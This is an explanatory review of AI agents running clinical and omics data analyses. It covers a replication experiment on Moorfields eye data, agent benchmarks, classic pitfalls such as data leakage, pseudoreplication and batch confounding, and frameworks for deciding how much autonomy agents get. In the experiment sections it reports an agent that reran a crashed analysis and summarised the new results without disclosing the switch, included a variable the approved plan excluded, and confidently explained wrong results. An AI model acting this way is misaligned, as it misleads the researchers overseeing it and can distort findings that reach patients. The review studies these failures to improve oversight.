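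The agent did copy the plan's complicated data layout, with several rows per eye. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce what a text describes more reliably than they follow instructions to leave something out. That is plausible, though the evidence is one variable in one plan. They also advise researchers to give a reason for every exclusion, which is odd, because they had done so here and it hadn't worked. Checking the model formula line by line, which they also recommend, would have caught the error every time.

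### When 1.075 and 1.434 mean the same thing

Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 where the original study reported 1.434. The ratios differ because the agent measured the effect of one extra letter of starting vision, while the original study measured the effect of five.

Hazard ratios multiply. If one letter raises the rate by a factor of 1.075, two letters raise it by 1.075 × 1.075, and five letters by 1.075 to the fifth power:

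1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 ≈ 1.436

This agrees with the original figure, allowing for rounding. (Multiplying 7.5 per cent by five gives 37.5 per cent, which is too low because it ignores the compounding.)

Specialists usually quote this effect per five letters, so a doctor who sees the per-letter ratio of 1.075 might conclude that five extra letters raise the rate by 7.5 per cent, when the data show about 44 per cent. The error grows with the difference in letters. For two eyes that start 20 letters apart, the correct ratio is about 4.2, and the misread one is about 1.3. The same error would occur if someone copied 1.075 into a review alongside results from studies that used the five-letter scale.

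### A better score from a worse analysis

In one run with the investigators' plan, Cowork switched from R, the language of the original script, to Python. The concordance for the first outcome rose from 0.749 to 0.867, so the model appeared much better at predicting which eyes would recover first.

Wu and colleagues attribute the inflated concordance to the agent splitting the data too finely. The plan called for dividing each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval, so that the model could handle characteristics that change over time. The original analysis had 35,949 rows and the agent's had 83,088. Cutting an interval in two adds no information about the patient, so it should not raise the concordance if the calculation is correct. The software may have treated some of the extra rows as separate eyes. Wu and colleagues note that nobody could have detected the over-splitting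 from the model's output alone. A reviewer could have found it by checking the number of rows in the log.

Python alone doesn't explain the error. Another Cowork run also used Python, but it included the right number of eyes, left out the injection count and got a hazard ratio of 1.427.

This error is harder to catch than the missing eyes because it makes the result look better. Researchers tend to look for bugs when a model performs badly, and few would look for one after seeing a concordance of 0.867.

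### Explanations for wrong results

The same Cowork run also reversed an effect. Its results implied that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. In its report, the agent called this association paradoxical and interpreted it confidently. A clinician would probably have first suspected a mistake in the code.

The sign check that Bertran and colleagues used would not have caught the error in this run, because the text matched the incorrect estimate.

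In another run, the agent falsely reported that the choice of drug had a significant effect on reaching 70 letters and concluded that one drug, aflibercept, was superior for this outcome. The original study had found no such effect. The same run's hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.427, close to the published figure, so one correct number in a report is little evidence that the others are correct.

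A third problem was an undisclosed rerun. In one Chat run, the script crashed because it entered vision as a set of categories. The agent fixed the problem, reran the analysis and summarised the new results without mentioning that it had replaced the first version. Anyone given the original script with the summary would not have known that the summary described a different analysis.

A clinician also rated the 17 narrative summaries. Eight were satisfactory on every criterion, seven had minor issues, and two had serious ones (the reversed effect and the claim about aflibercept). However, of the eight satisfactory summaries, three came from runs that had dropped 184 eyes, four from runs that had included the forbidden injection count, and only one from a run with neither error.

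### Good plans, wrong code

The agent's most precise plan, written in the Chat run that later crashed, specified vision as a continuous measure, per five letters, but the script used categories. The most detailed plan, from a Cowork run, excluded the injection count, but the code included it, and the hazard ratio fell to 1.329. The least specific plan led to the only analysis with neither of the two main errors.

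Nine plans are too few to show that planning and coding skill are unrelated, and Wu and colleagues say only that the two did not go together in this small sample. But a couple of clear cases are enough to show a risk for oversight. Even after a statistician reads and approves an agent's plan, the code may do something else.

A smaller demonstration in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Tools in Health Research*, a 2026 perspective article in *npj Digital Medicine*, shows a similar gap. Population-health researchers asked an AI system to estimate the causal effect of smoking on heart attack risk. Epidemiologists often begin such a question with a *causal diagram*, in which arrows show what influences what. They use it to decide which variables to adjust for. Age affects both smoking and heart attacks, so the analysis should adjust for it. Smoking causes heart attacks partly by damaging the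 arteries, so adjusting for arterial damage would hide part of the effect.

In one attempt, the system wrote working code and produced statistics without any causal reasoning. In another, it drew a causal diagram with no meaningful connection to medical knowledge, then ignored the diagram when it ran the analysis. Ignoring it arguably did no harm, since following a meaningless diagram would not have helped. But a reader who saw the diagram in the report would naturally assume that it had guided the choice of variables. These two examples show that such failures can happen, but not how often.

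### Why repeating the run did not help

Repeated runs of one model can agree on a wrong answer. All six Chat and Code runs in which the agent wrote its own plan selected the same wrong cohort of 5,794 eyes. With the three Cowork runs included, a majority vote would still choose the wrong cohort, seven to two.

Repeating an analysis exposes errors that vary from run to run. If each run had an independent 20 per cent chance of using the strict inequality, all six would use it in about one of every 16,000 sets of six runs (0.2 to the sixth power). Six identical mistakes therefore suggest that the model tends to make this error, and more runs of the same kind would mostly have repeated it. The injection count is an even clearer case, because all eight completed runs that followed the investigators' plan included it, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

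The Code runs were the most alike. Their three plans were nearly identical, including the same gaps in how they handled vision and injections, and two of the three analyses matched in every reported detail.

The two Cowork runs with 5,978 eyes differed from the majority, which would have given an attentive researcher a reason to check the inclusion rule. But the researcher would have had to investigate the disagreement rather than accept the majority result, which was wrong.

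### The original analysis had faults too

Wu and colleagues tested one agent on one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Real hospital records contain duplicates, impossible values and missing entries, so an agent that works from raw data has more chances to make errors. The three modes also differed in their tools and interfaces, so it is hard to say whether autonomy itself caused any of the differences in their results.

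A less obvious problem is that the reference analysis was not fully correct either. A Cox model assumes that hazard ratios stay constant over time. If good starting vision helped a great deal in the first year and hardly at all in the fifth, a single ratio would blur the two. Wu and colleagues found that several important variables in the original models violated this assumption. The original code also did not account for eyes that belonged to the same patient. Two eyes in one person tend to fare alike, so counting them as independent usually makes the results look more certain than they are. (Ang and colleagues' warning about counting cells instead of donors is about the same mistake.)

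An agent that noticed these faults and fitted a better model might have got a different hazard ratio, which the scores would have counted as a deviation from the original. None did, although in one run the agent mentioned the assumption in its plan without writing code to test it.

When Wu and colleagues later repeated the exercise and explicitly asked for diagnostics, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. Omitted diagnostics are therefore one of the easier failures to fix, since a team can write them into the plan. This would not fix the injection count, because the instruction was already in the plan and the agent did not follow it.

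### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

Much stronger models have appeared since Sonnet 4.6. In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one attempt at each of 75 tasks with real patient data, from correcting X-ray reports to predicting cancer survival. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at 57.3 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each succeeded at 50.7 per cent.

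Making predictions from health records was among the easier tasks, but auditing the quality of records remained difficult. For the auditing task, the researchers planted errors in hospital data, such as physiologically impossible values, and an agent passed only if it found all the required ones. Results from the cleaned Moorfields data may therefore not carry over to messier records.

However, the benchmark does not show whether these models still make Sonnet 4.6's mistakes. It scores predictions against known outcomes, and a model can predict well without following the analysis plan. Including the number of injections might improve predictions of which eyes recover, although it distorts the estimate of starting vision's effect. To find out, someone would have to compare the newer models' code with a plan line by line, as Wu and colleagues did.

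The same general type of error still appeared after that study. *Beyond Execution* (2026), which covers AI agents in scientific research generally, uses the term *methodological hallucinations* for cases where code runs but silently violates constraints that researchers fixed in advance. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports subtle inference errors even when agents received a well-defined hypothesis to test. For hospital records, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) in *ProCARE* describe code that departs from the declared analysis as a recurring failure that limits even Claude Code.

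The extent of the errors depends heavily on the model. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested models that a research group can run on its own computers, which is useful when patient data may not leave the building. The models prepared data from a study that had followed the same people for years. To see how mistakes would affect later findings, the researchers ran six simple regressions on the prepared data, such as one relating body mass index to ethnicity. With the best model, Gemma 4 31B, all six coefficients matched the correct ones exactly. The worst, Ministral 3 14B, also produced scripts that ran without warnings and variables that looked well formed. The researchers found its errors only when they compared the data with the correct version cell by cell.

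Older models have also described studies better than they implemented them. Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, asked models to reconstruct the design of 46 studies of medicines in everyday use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did well on the parts that can be written in prose, such as the type of study and who was eligible, but badly at listing the codes that identify a drug or a diagnosis in a database. The best agreement with the real protocols on any coding system was 28.6 per cent. If the codes for heart attack are wrong, a query will still return a table of patients, but it can include the wrong people.

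*Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o agents tried to reproduce published Alzheimer's research, their statistical methods differed somewhat from the originals in every attempt. Some of these differences may reflect missing information, because the prompts did not include the earlier papers that the studies relied on for details of their methods.

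### Two approaches with better results

*Agentic AI for Clinical Outcomes Research, Population Health Management Analyses* estimated how common six conditions were in insurance claims, once with conventional programming and once with an agent. The estimates were practically the same, and the analysis with the agent took roughly 80 to 90 per cent less time. People validated the work at several points, so the result supports the use of supervised agents but doesn't show what errors appear without review.

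The time saving is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' view that checking code line by line takes so long that it offsets much of the gain. The difference may be due to the task. Estimating how many people have a condition requires a good definition of the condition, but far fewer modelling decisions than analysing when eyes recover.

The other approach removes the step at which Sonnet 4.6 made the most errors. *From study design to executable code* describes THESEUS, a system for observational studies that imitate a clinical trial. A language model turns the description of a study into a structured specification, which researchers review and finalise. A fixed program then converts the specification into code. Because the language model never writes the analysis code, it cannot approve one formula and program another.

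This approach works only where the data follow a common format and the analysis fits an existing template. The language model extracted the main settings with high accuracy, but it can still misread the study description. Such a mistake would appear in a short specification that researchers read before anything runs, rather than in a long script.

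## What goes wrong in unreviewed preprocessing and data integration?

The Moorfields eye data reached the agent as one clean table from one hospital. Studies that combine data from several hospitals, laboratories or scanners must first clean and merge it, and mistakes made at this stage are hard to spot later because everyone who uses the processed table takes it as given. Four of these mistakes have a long history in biomedical research: data leakage, counting cells or scans as if each were a patient, batch correction that creates differences between groups, and normalisation that encodes each sample's diagnosis in its data. In the published cases, people made these mistakes without using AI agents. Agents now carry out the same steps, but there is much less evidence on how often they make the same mistakes.

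### Predicting a diagnosis from random numbers

*Data leakage* happens when information from the test data or the outcome enters the steps that build a model, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard example in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*.

Hastie and colleagues simulated a study of 50 people, half of them with a disease, in which all 5,000 measurements on each person were random numbers. No model can predict the disease from these, so any model will be wrong about half the time on new people. The simulated analysis picked the 100 measurements that correlated most strongly with the diagnosis, then tested a simple model on those 100 by *cross-validation*. Cross-validation means setting some people aside, fitting the model to the rest, predicting the people set aside, and repeating this until everyone has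 had a turn. Over 50 simulations, the average cross-validation error was 3 per cent, far below the true error rate of about 50 per cent.

This result occurs because the search selects measurements that correlate with the diagnosis by chance. Among 50 people, a random measurement typically has a correlation of about 0.14 with the diagnosis, positive or negative. With 5,000 measurements to choose from, the best 100 all have correlations stronger than about 0.33. These chance correlations are found across all 50 people, including those the analyst later sets aside as a test. If the analyst instead repeats the search in every round, using only the people not set aside, the error returns to about 50 per cent.

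A paper based on the faulty version could truthfully say that its authors had cross-validated the model, and the cross-validation code would contain no bug. The fault lies in the order of the steps. Other kinds of preparation can leak in the same way. If two scans of one patient fall on opposite sides of the split, the model can recognise the patient. If an analyst copies rare cases to balance the groups before splitting the data, the same case can end up on both sides. (In testing NeuroAgent, Zhong and colleagues avoided both problems by splitting the data by person and copying cases only within the training data.)

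A reviewer can expose this kind of leakage by shuffling the diagnoses among the patients and rerunning everything from the first step that uses the diagnosis. Without leakage, accuracy should fall to chance. In the textbook example, it would stay at about 97 per cent.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The count includes only papers where someone looked for leakage and found it, so it is a poor measure of how common leakage is overall. They also re-examined forecasts of civil war in which complex models had seemed to beat older, simpler ones, and found that the advantage disappeared once they fixed the leaks.

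### 10,000 cells from 20 patients

Cells from one person share that person's genes, age and medication, as well as whatever happened to the sample on its way to the laboratory. They therefore resemble each other more than cells from different people do. Statisticians measure this resemblance by the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is 0 if cells from one person are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. With *m* cells per person, the *design effect* shows how much the resemblance inflates the variance of an average:

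design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If a study has 500 cells from each of 20 patients and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9. The 10,000 cells then carry about as much information about an average as 10,000 / 50.9 ≈ 196 independent observations.

Treating the cells as independent makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about 7, the square root of 50.9. If ten of the patients have a disease and ten don't, a gene unrelated to the disease will still show a significant difference at the 5 per cent level about 78 per cent of the time (assuming normally distributed averages). Sequencing more cells hardly helps. With 5,000 cells per patient, the effective number of cells rises from 196 to just under 200, and it can never exceed 200, the number of patients divided by ρ.

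Even 196 is optimistic, because the calculation treats ρ as known. In practice, the analyst has only 20 patients from which to estimate how much patients differ from each other. Analysts commonly address this by averaging each patient's cells into one value per gene and comparing the 20 values for each gene.

This mistake, known as *pseudoreplication*, is easy to miss because it produces a very large sample and tiny p-values, which look like strengths. Ang and colleagues describe it as an established problem in bioinformatics that AI did not create. They worry that when one agent plans, runs, interprets and reports the analysis, a wrong unit chosen at the start can pass through every later stage without independent review. A quick test is to average the data by patient and see which findings remain. Another is to shuffle the diagnosis between whole patients, keeping each patient's cells together.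 If the shuffled data also yield a hundred significant genes, the original hundred are weak evidence of a link to the diagnosis.

### When batches overlap with the disease

A laboratory that measures gene activity in 200 people rarely does it all in one day. Samples run in March may read slightly higher than samples run in June because the chemicals came from a different lot. If every batch has the same mix of patients and controls, this batch effect adds noise but does not favour either group. But if the laboratory ran most of the patients in March, a gene can look more active in patients even though the difference comes only from the month.

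*Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* recounts an extreme case, in which a study compared gene activity in two ethnic groups. Akey and colleagues found that most of the European data dated from two years before the Asian data. That gap probably caused more than 4,000 of the reported differences. Statistical correction can do very little for such a design, because the effects of ancestry and year are almost inseparable in the data.

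With partial overlap, a correction is possible but can remove part of a real difference. The simplest method subtracts each batch's average from every sample in it. Suppose a gene reads 10 in patients and 6 in controls, and there is no batch effect. One batch has nine patients and one control, so its average is 9.6. The other has one patient and nine controls, so its average is 6.4. After the subtraction, patients average 0.72 and controls −0.72, so the real difference of 4 has shrunk to 1.44.

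To avoid this, some tools use the diagnoses to estimate the batch effect and the disease effect together, then subtract only the batch effect. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) showed in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* how this can produce false findings. Any estimate of a batch effect is slightly off, and subtracting it shifts every sample in the batch by the same error. If one batch consists mostly of patients and the other mostly of controls, the shift looks like an effect of the disease. The corrected table does not record the uncertainty in the estimate, so a later test treats the data as if they had all come from a single batch.

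In their formulas, the comparison between groups in a batch with *a* patients and *b* controls has a weight of 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*), and the weights of the batches add up. If one batch has 10 patients and 50 controls and the other has 50 patients and 10 controls, each contributes 8.3, for a total of 16.7. An analyst who corrects for the batches and then ignores them assumes a comparison of 60 patients with 60 controls, which has a weight of 30, and so understates the variance of the difference by a factor of 1.8.

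If the data are normally distributed, a test at the 5 per cent level now gives false positives about 14 per cent of the time, and a test at the 0.1 per cent level gives them about 1.4 per cent of the time, 14 times too often. The inflation is worst at strict thresholds, which studies of thousands of genes rely on. Collecting ten times as many samples in the same proportions leaves the factor of 1.8 unchanged. In simulations with this design, Nygaard and colleagues still found the problem with 1,200 samples.

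They also reanalysed a published experiment that compared Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis, with a generic version. Several batches contained only one of the two drugs. After a group-preserving correction with the popular program ComBat, 2,011 genes seemed to respond differently to the two drugs. When they left the data uncorrected and included batch in the statistical model instead, 11 genes did. The original researchers had reported hundreds of differences, but had processed the data differently. Their analysis also involved pseudoreplication, because they had counted two readings of the same biological sample as separate observations.

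*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* calls it a "one-step" method to include batch in the final model instead of correcting the data before analysis. This is usually safer, but it is awkward when one team or agent prepares the data and another analyses them. The analysts may receive a file labelled "batch-corrected" without learning that the correction used the diagnoses.

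Before correction, a table of patients and controls per batch shows any imbalance that puts the results at risk. To expose the error, Nygaard and colleagues replaced the real measurements with random numbers, kept everyone in their original batch and group, and ran the whole procedure. It still found differences between the groups. A test that shuffles diagnoses instead has to do so within each batch, before the correction, because shuffling across the whole study would tend to even out the batches and remove the imbalance that causes the error.

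### A shrimp virus in adrenal tumours

In the best-known recent case, *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Knight and colleagues, 2020) claimed that different cancers carry distinct mixtures of bacteria and viruses, and that traces of microbial DNA in blood might be used for diagnosis. The study used sequencing data on 33 types of cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. Most of its models were 95 to 100 per cent accurate.

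Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because many of the models relied on microbes that nobody had ever found in humans. They checked the raw data and found that the microbe counts were wrong from the start. Tumour samples contain mostly human DNA. Poore and colleagues had removed the reads that matched the human genome, but the matching was imperfect and left more than a million human reads in an average sample. They then compared the remaining reads with a database of microbial genomes that did not include the human genome. Many draft bacterial genomes contain pieces of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial, so human reads matched them. In bladder cancer, the original study had counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while the reanalysis found 36.

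The normalisation, which was meant to remove batch effects, caused a separate problem. The method, Voom-SNM, converts read counts to logarithms and then adjusts for batches while preserving differences between biological groups. Zero has no logarithm, so the conversion first adds half a read to each count. It also scales the result by the sample's total number of reads, so zeros from samples of different sizes become different numbers. Gihawi and colleagues suspect that information about cancer type leaked into the data when the method adjusted these numbers, though they could not establish exactly where the procedure went wrong. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, a later review, also concludes that the leak occurred during normalisation.

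The clearest example is *Hepandensovirus*. One of the critics told Retraction Watch that this virus infects shrimp. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from it. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had the same value for the virus, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. A model could pick out 90 per cent of these adrenal cancers by checking for that number, and the virus became the most important feature in the model for this cancer.

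Gihawi and colleagues then ran a test that any team could copy. They selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data held no information. Using the original code, they trained models on the normalised values for the same samples to recognise each of 32 cancer types. The typical model recognised 94 per cent of cases of its cancer and correctly ruled out 90 per cent of the other samples. For 14 of the 32 cancers, the models did at least as well as the published ones.

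Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed this error, because the normalisation had added the same artificial signal to their samples. The original team knew about contamination and batch effects and had taken steps to remove both, but the normalisation meant to correct for batch effects introduced a new artefact.

The team defended its work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), arguing that new analyses with updated methods supported the original conclusion. *Nature* asked experts to review the criticism and the response, and retracted the original paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. By then other papers had cited it 610 times and a start-up had grown out of it, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). Knight has since said that the retraction was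 warranted but that the main conclusions are true, Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

The error also spread to other groups, who downloaded the processed table and found further associations in more than a dozen studies. One of these studies, by Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, claimed to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. Their *Retraction Note* explains that they later repeated the work with an updated pipeline, could not reproduce their results, and withdrew the paper.

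Tumours may still contain microbes. *The new microbiome on the block* points to decades of experimental evidence for them in at least some types of cancer. But the amounts are tiny, so contamination and batch effects can easily outweigh the real signal. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* notes that these problems are much smaller in stool samples, which are full of microbes.

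### The errors that reached trial patients at Duke

The cancer microbiome paper led to other papers and a company. An earlier case at Duke University affected the treatment of people with cancer.

In 2006 a group led by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins reported that gene activity in laboratory-grown cancer cells could predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two of their biostatisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to look into it. Baggerly and Coombes could not reproduce the results from the published data and gradually worked out what must have happened.

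The data contained several kinds of error that would not stop a program from running. Several gene lists were off by one row, so they contained each gene's neighbour in the table instead of the gene itself. In some datasets the labels for "sensitive" and "resistant" cells were swapped, which would lead a model to recommend a drug to the patients least likely to benefit. Some samples appeared more than once, a few with contradictory labels.

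Duke had meanwhile started three trials in which the predictions helped decide which chemotherapy people with lung or breast cancer received. Baggerly and Coombes published their findings in 2009 in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* and warned that the errors might be putting patients at risk. Duke stopped enrolling patients and commissioned an outside review, but did not give the reviewers the statisticians' latest objections. The trials resumed in early 2010 but ended for good later that year, after a newsletter reported that Potti had made false claims in his CV. More than a hundred patients had enrolled by then.

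Unlike the other cases, this one involved more than honest mistakes, since the US Office of Research Integrity found in 2015 that Potti had committed research misconduct by including false data in his work. Still, Baggerly and Coombes argued that the most common errors in this kind of analysis are simple, such as shifted rows, and that poor documentation hides them. Outsiders took years to uncover errors that someone with the original files and code could have found much sooner.

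### Benchmarks of omics and imaging agents

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, gave agents 50 tasks with real data, including batch correction, labelling cell types and combining several kinds of measurement. They tested eight language models with three ways of organising an agent, and compared the agents' output with a reference script's. The best agreement was only about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

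Task failures often began in data processing. In one task, the agent had to match single cells to locations in a tissue, but it did not convert the gene names to the standard identifiers required for matching. The next step failed, which made the error visible. In another task, which maps how groups of cells relate to each other, the agent left out a step that removes noise. It still produced a map, but with fewer connections than the reference. In other cases, the agent used different settings for discarding poor-quality cells and produced a table of a different size.

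Good plans did not predict success here either. One model planned about as well as the best ones but completed far fewer tasks. More detailed instructions improved the plans and the code, but did not significantly raise the share of tasks the agents completed.

The score of 0.4 measures similarity to the reference, and a result can differ from the reference and still be biologically sound. The researchers also checked some tasks against known biological labels, and the two measures usually agreed. The exception was a batch-correction task with a tool called Scanorama, where the agents' results scored above 0.6 on the biological measure whether or not they resembled the reference. The eight models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are not estimates of what current agents can do.

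A good preprocessing score can be misleading. Data processed by GenoMAS, the team of agents that searches for disease genes, scored 89 per cent for similarity to data prepared by experts, but its gene lists reached an F1 of only 60.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues calculated the similarity by multiplying the overlap in variables, the overlap in patients, and the average correlation between matching values. A table can score well on all three and still have a problem in the few columns that matter most, such as diagnosis. Preprocessing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the statistical analysis adds its own errors and even the human experts' gene lists were far from perfect.

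NeuroAgent's headline figure for brain scans is 84.8 per cent "end-to-end preprocessing step correctness", which means that 28 of 33 scripts passed five checks. The code had to be valid Python, call the right tool, read from and write to the right folders, and meet requirements specific to the step, such as correct file names. None of the checks examined a processed scan, so a script could pass all five and still leave part of the skull in an image of the brain.

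The 84.8 per cent figure also describes single steps, and preprocessing a scan takes several. If five steps each had an independent 84.8 per cent chance of being right, only 44 per cent of scans would be preprocessed without an error, before any retries. With 33 cases, the uncertainty is large (roughly 69 to 93 per cent). Only the best of 12 freely available models scored 84.8 per cent, and three others scored 72.7 per cent, the figure Zhong and colleagues give in their conclusion.

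Agents did worse at combining the data. They had to build a table that matched each person's scans by date, sometimes with scans missing. The best models got four of eight cases completely right. Agents typically struggled to work out which scan belonged to which person and visit, and a mistake there can pair a patient's brain scan with a test result from a different year.

Zhong and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that NeuroAgent's preprocessing works. Models trained on its output distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.95. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would give 0.5.) The researchers did not compare these models with ones trained on data that people had preprocessed in the usual way.

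The neutral value of 50 per cent that the researchers entered for missing scans may also have leaked information about the diagnosis, because whether people had a scan was related to whether they had Alzheimer's. Of the 469 people who had a scan for the protein tau, 13 per cent had Alzheimer's, compared with 41 per cent of the 1,001 without one. A model given only whether each person had this scan would reach an AUC of about 0.64. The final model received the filled-in values as inputs and could have learned to recognise them, much as the cancer models learned to recognise 3.078874655, but whether it did is unknown. Scoring it only on people who had every type of scan would help to settle the question.

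The agent also found the thinning of the brain's cortex that doctors expect in Alzheimer's disease, but it took the thickness measurements from a summary table that appears to come from a group at the University of California, San Francisco. If so, the result is evidence about the agent's statistics, not its preprocessing.

### Which of these errors have agents actually made?

Agents have left out processing steps, failed to match gene names, chosen different rules for discarding cells and assigned scans to the wrong rows. Comparing their output with a correct result reveals these failures of execution.

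The four classic errors, by contrast, are failures of judgement about the study design, and the three benchmarks do not show how often agents commit them. For example, each single-cell task was built around a particular tool, so the batch-correction tasks test whether an agent can run the correction, but not whether it would notice that nearly all the patients were in one batch and refuse. We can reasonably expect agents to count cells as patients or correct for batches in ways that create differences, but these benchmarks have not shown that they do.

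Agents could prove better than people at avoiding these errors. Warnings about all four are common in the textbooks and articles used to train language models, and boredom won't lead an agent to skip splitting data by patient. But an agent can still break a rule it has been given, as happened with the injection count in the Moorfields experiment.

Data leakage is the error that agents seem most likely to make worse. An agent that builds a prediction model tries one version after another and keeps those with the highest scores, and leakage raises the score. Suppose an agent tries 30 versions of a pipeline, and in two of them it happens to select the measurements before splitting the data. Those two will probably score highest, and the agent will keep one of them. Withholding the final test data, as Martinek and colleagues do with Agentomics-ML, protects against leaks that arise while the agent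 is working, but not if the diagnosis was already in the table that the agent received.

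## How much autonomy should the system have, and over which decisions?

Agentomics-ML has more freedom than PROTEUS to choose its methods but less freedom to choose its research questions, so it is hard to say which is more autonomous. A research group that uses either system needs to know who makes each decision, which a single autonomy score would not show.

Single autonomy scales are still common. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which covers automated research across the sciences, uses a scale in which people verify the system's work at level 2, the system leads and people assist at level 3, and the system works autonomously at level 4. Most current systems are at level 2 and differ mainly in how much of the research they cover. A program that writes one script can therefore be at the same level as an agent that runs a whole analysis, as long as a person checks the output.

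The *npj Digital Medicine* perspective with the smoking example proposes five levels of AI autonomy for health research, starting with tightly supervised tasks. Researchers use them to decide how much AI should contribute at each stage of a project. Setting a level for each stage is more useful than setting one for the whole system, but stages are still broad. Preprocessing, for instance, includes both renaming columns and deciding who counts as a patient.

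### Seven kinds of decision

A widely used scale in research on how people work with machines had ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rated the level of automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With this approach, a hospital group might let an agent collect laboratory results and fit models by itself, while a statistician decides which model to report and whether to overwrite a dataset.

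Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A statistician who used to write code now has to find mistakes in an agent's code, which is a different skill.

The four functions fit data analysis imperfectly because the analysis stage involves many decisions. Choosing covariates counts as analysing information, yet it can reverse the conclusion. Ang and colleagues therefore divide the work into seven domains in what they call a decision-rights profile. *Decision rights* specify which analytical choices a system may make alone, which it may only propose, and which it may not change.

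| Domain | Typical decisions | What a bad choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which datasets and samples to use, whom to exclude | Change the study population |
| Methods | Software, reference genome, analysis strategy | Make later steps incompatible with the data |
| Parameters | Thresholds, filters, database versions | Add or remove findings |
| Statistics | Estimand, covariates, missing data, unit of analysis | Invalidate the inference |
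| Execution | Running and retrying code, installing software, overwriting files | Destroy data or hide a repair |
| Interpretation | Naming cell types, claiming causes or clinical relevance | Overstate the evidence |
| Reporting | Which results go into figures and conclusions | Hide unfavourable results |

In each domain, an agent may have no authority, or it may have permission to recommend, to act after approval, to act alone within a set policy, or to act without limits. Ang and colleagues add the labels "unclear" and "not reported" for published systems. They needed these labels because papers commonly described autonomous execution, interpretation and reporting but were less consistent about who controlled the data, parameters and statistics. This incomplete reporting leaves readers uninformed about some of the choices that affect conclusions most, though it doesn't prove that the agents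 made those choices without limits.

The risk of a decision varies between studies, so Ang and colleagues also rate each action by whether the team can undo it, how much an error would affect the study, and how sensitive the data are. For example, an agent can safely try several *clustering resolutions* (settings that control how finely software divides cells into groups) if it works on a copy, keeps every result and labels the work exploratory. The risk rises if a clinical claim is based on one resolution and the results from the others are not kept.

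One view is that a person should approve any causal or clinical interpretation, any release of sensitive data, and any change to the study population, primary estimand, genome build or inferential model.

A decision in one domain can also change another. A quality filter for cells is a parameter, but if a stricter setting removes every cell from one donor, it also changes the cohort. Permission to "adjust filters" therefore needs a condition, such as requiring the agent to stop if a filter removes a donor entirely. Ang and colleagues present the profile as an untested proposal and suggest that independent researchers apply it to the same publications to see whether they agree.

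### Approval before or after the action

A person can review an agent's decision before it takes effect or afterwards. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) defines both arrangements for AI in patient care, and the definitions carry over to research. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews the system's output and decides whether and how to use it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts first and people review its actions later, often only a sample or the cases the system flags as uncertain.

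In a research group, a human in the loop might approve a new list of covariates before the agent refits the model, while a human on the loop would let the agent refit it overnight and read the log in the morning.

Reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards works only if people find errors while they can still correct them. They usually can in an exploratory analysis of copied data, but nobody can undo a premature look at the outcomes of a trial. If an agent compares the treatment groups too early, the statistician who reads the log also learns the result, and the team can't erase that knowledge even if it wipes the agent's memory.

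Poursoltan and colleagues think that keeping a human in the loop may remain the right arrangement for many uses in the long term, and they don't regard full automation as the natural goal.

### Five criteria for setting the limit

How much autonomy the system should have depends mostly on the purpose of the study. If an exploratory finding is wrong, researchers can still catch the error when they test it later, unless nobody runs the test or other groups build on the finding first, as they did with the cancer microbiome data. The analysis in a confirmatory trial is itself that test, so researchers don't have the same second chance to catch an error.

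The system's autonomy should also depend on the consequences for patients. A wrong gene list may waste a laboratory's time, but the wrong predictions at Duke helped decide which chemotherapy people received. Even exploratory work can have serious consequences if a hospital acts on it.

How easily a decision can be reversed depends partly on how the team sets up the work. If the system drops 200 patients from a copy of the table, the team can easily restore them from the original, but deleting them from the only table is hard to undo. Sending their genomes to an outside company is also hard to undo.

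An error that produces an empty table is easy to notice because it stops the next step. A strict inequality that drops 3 per cent of eyes is harder to notice, since the analysis still runs and the result looks plausible. Decisions that can introduce errors like this need more protection than their technical difficulty would suggest.

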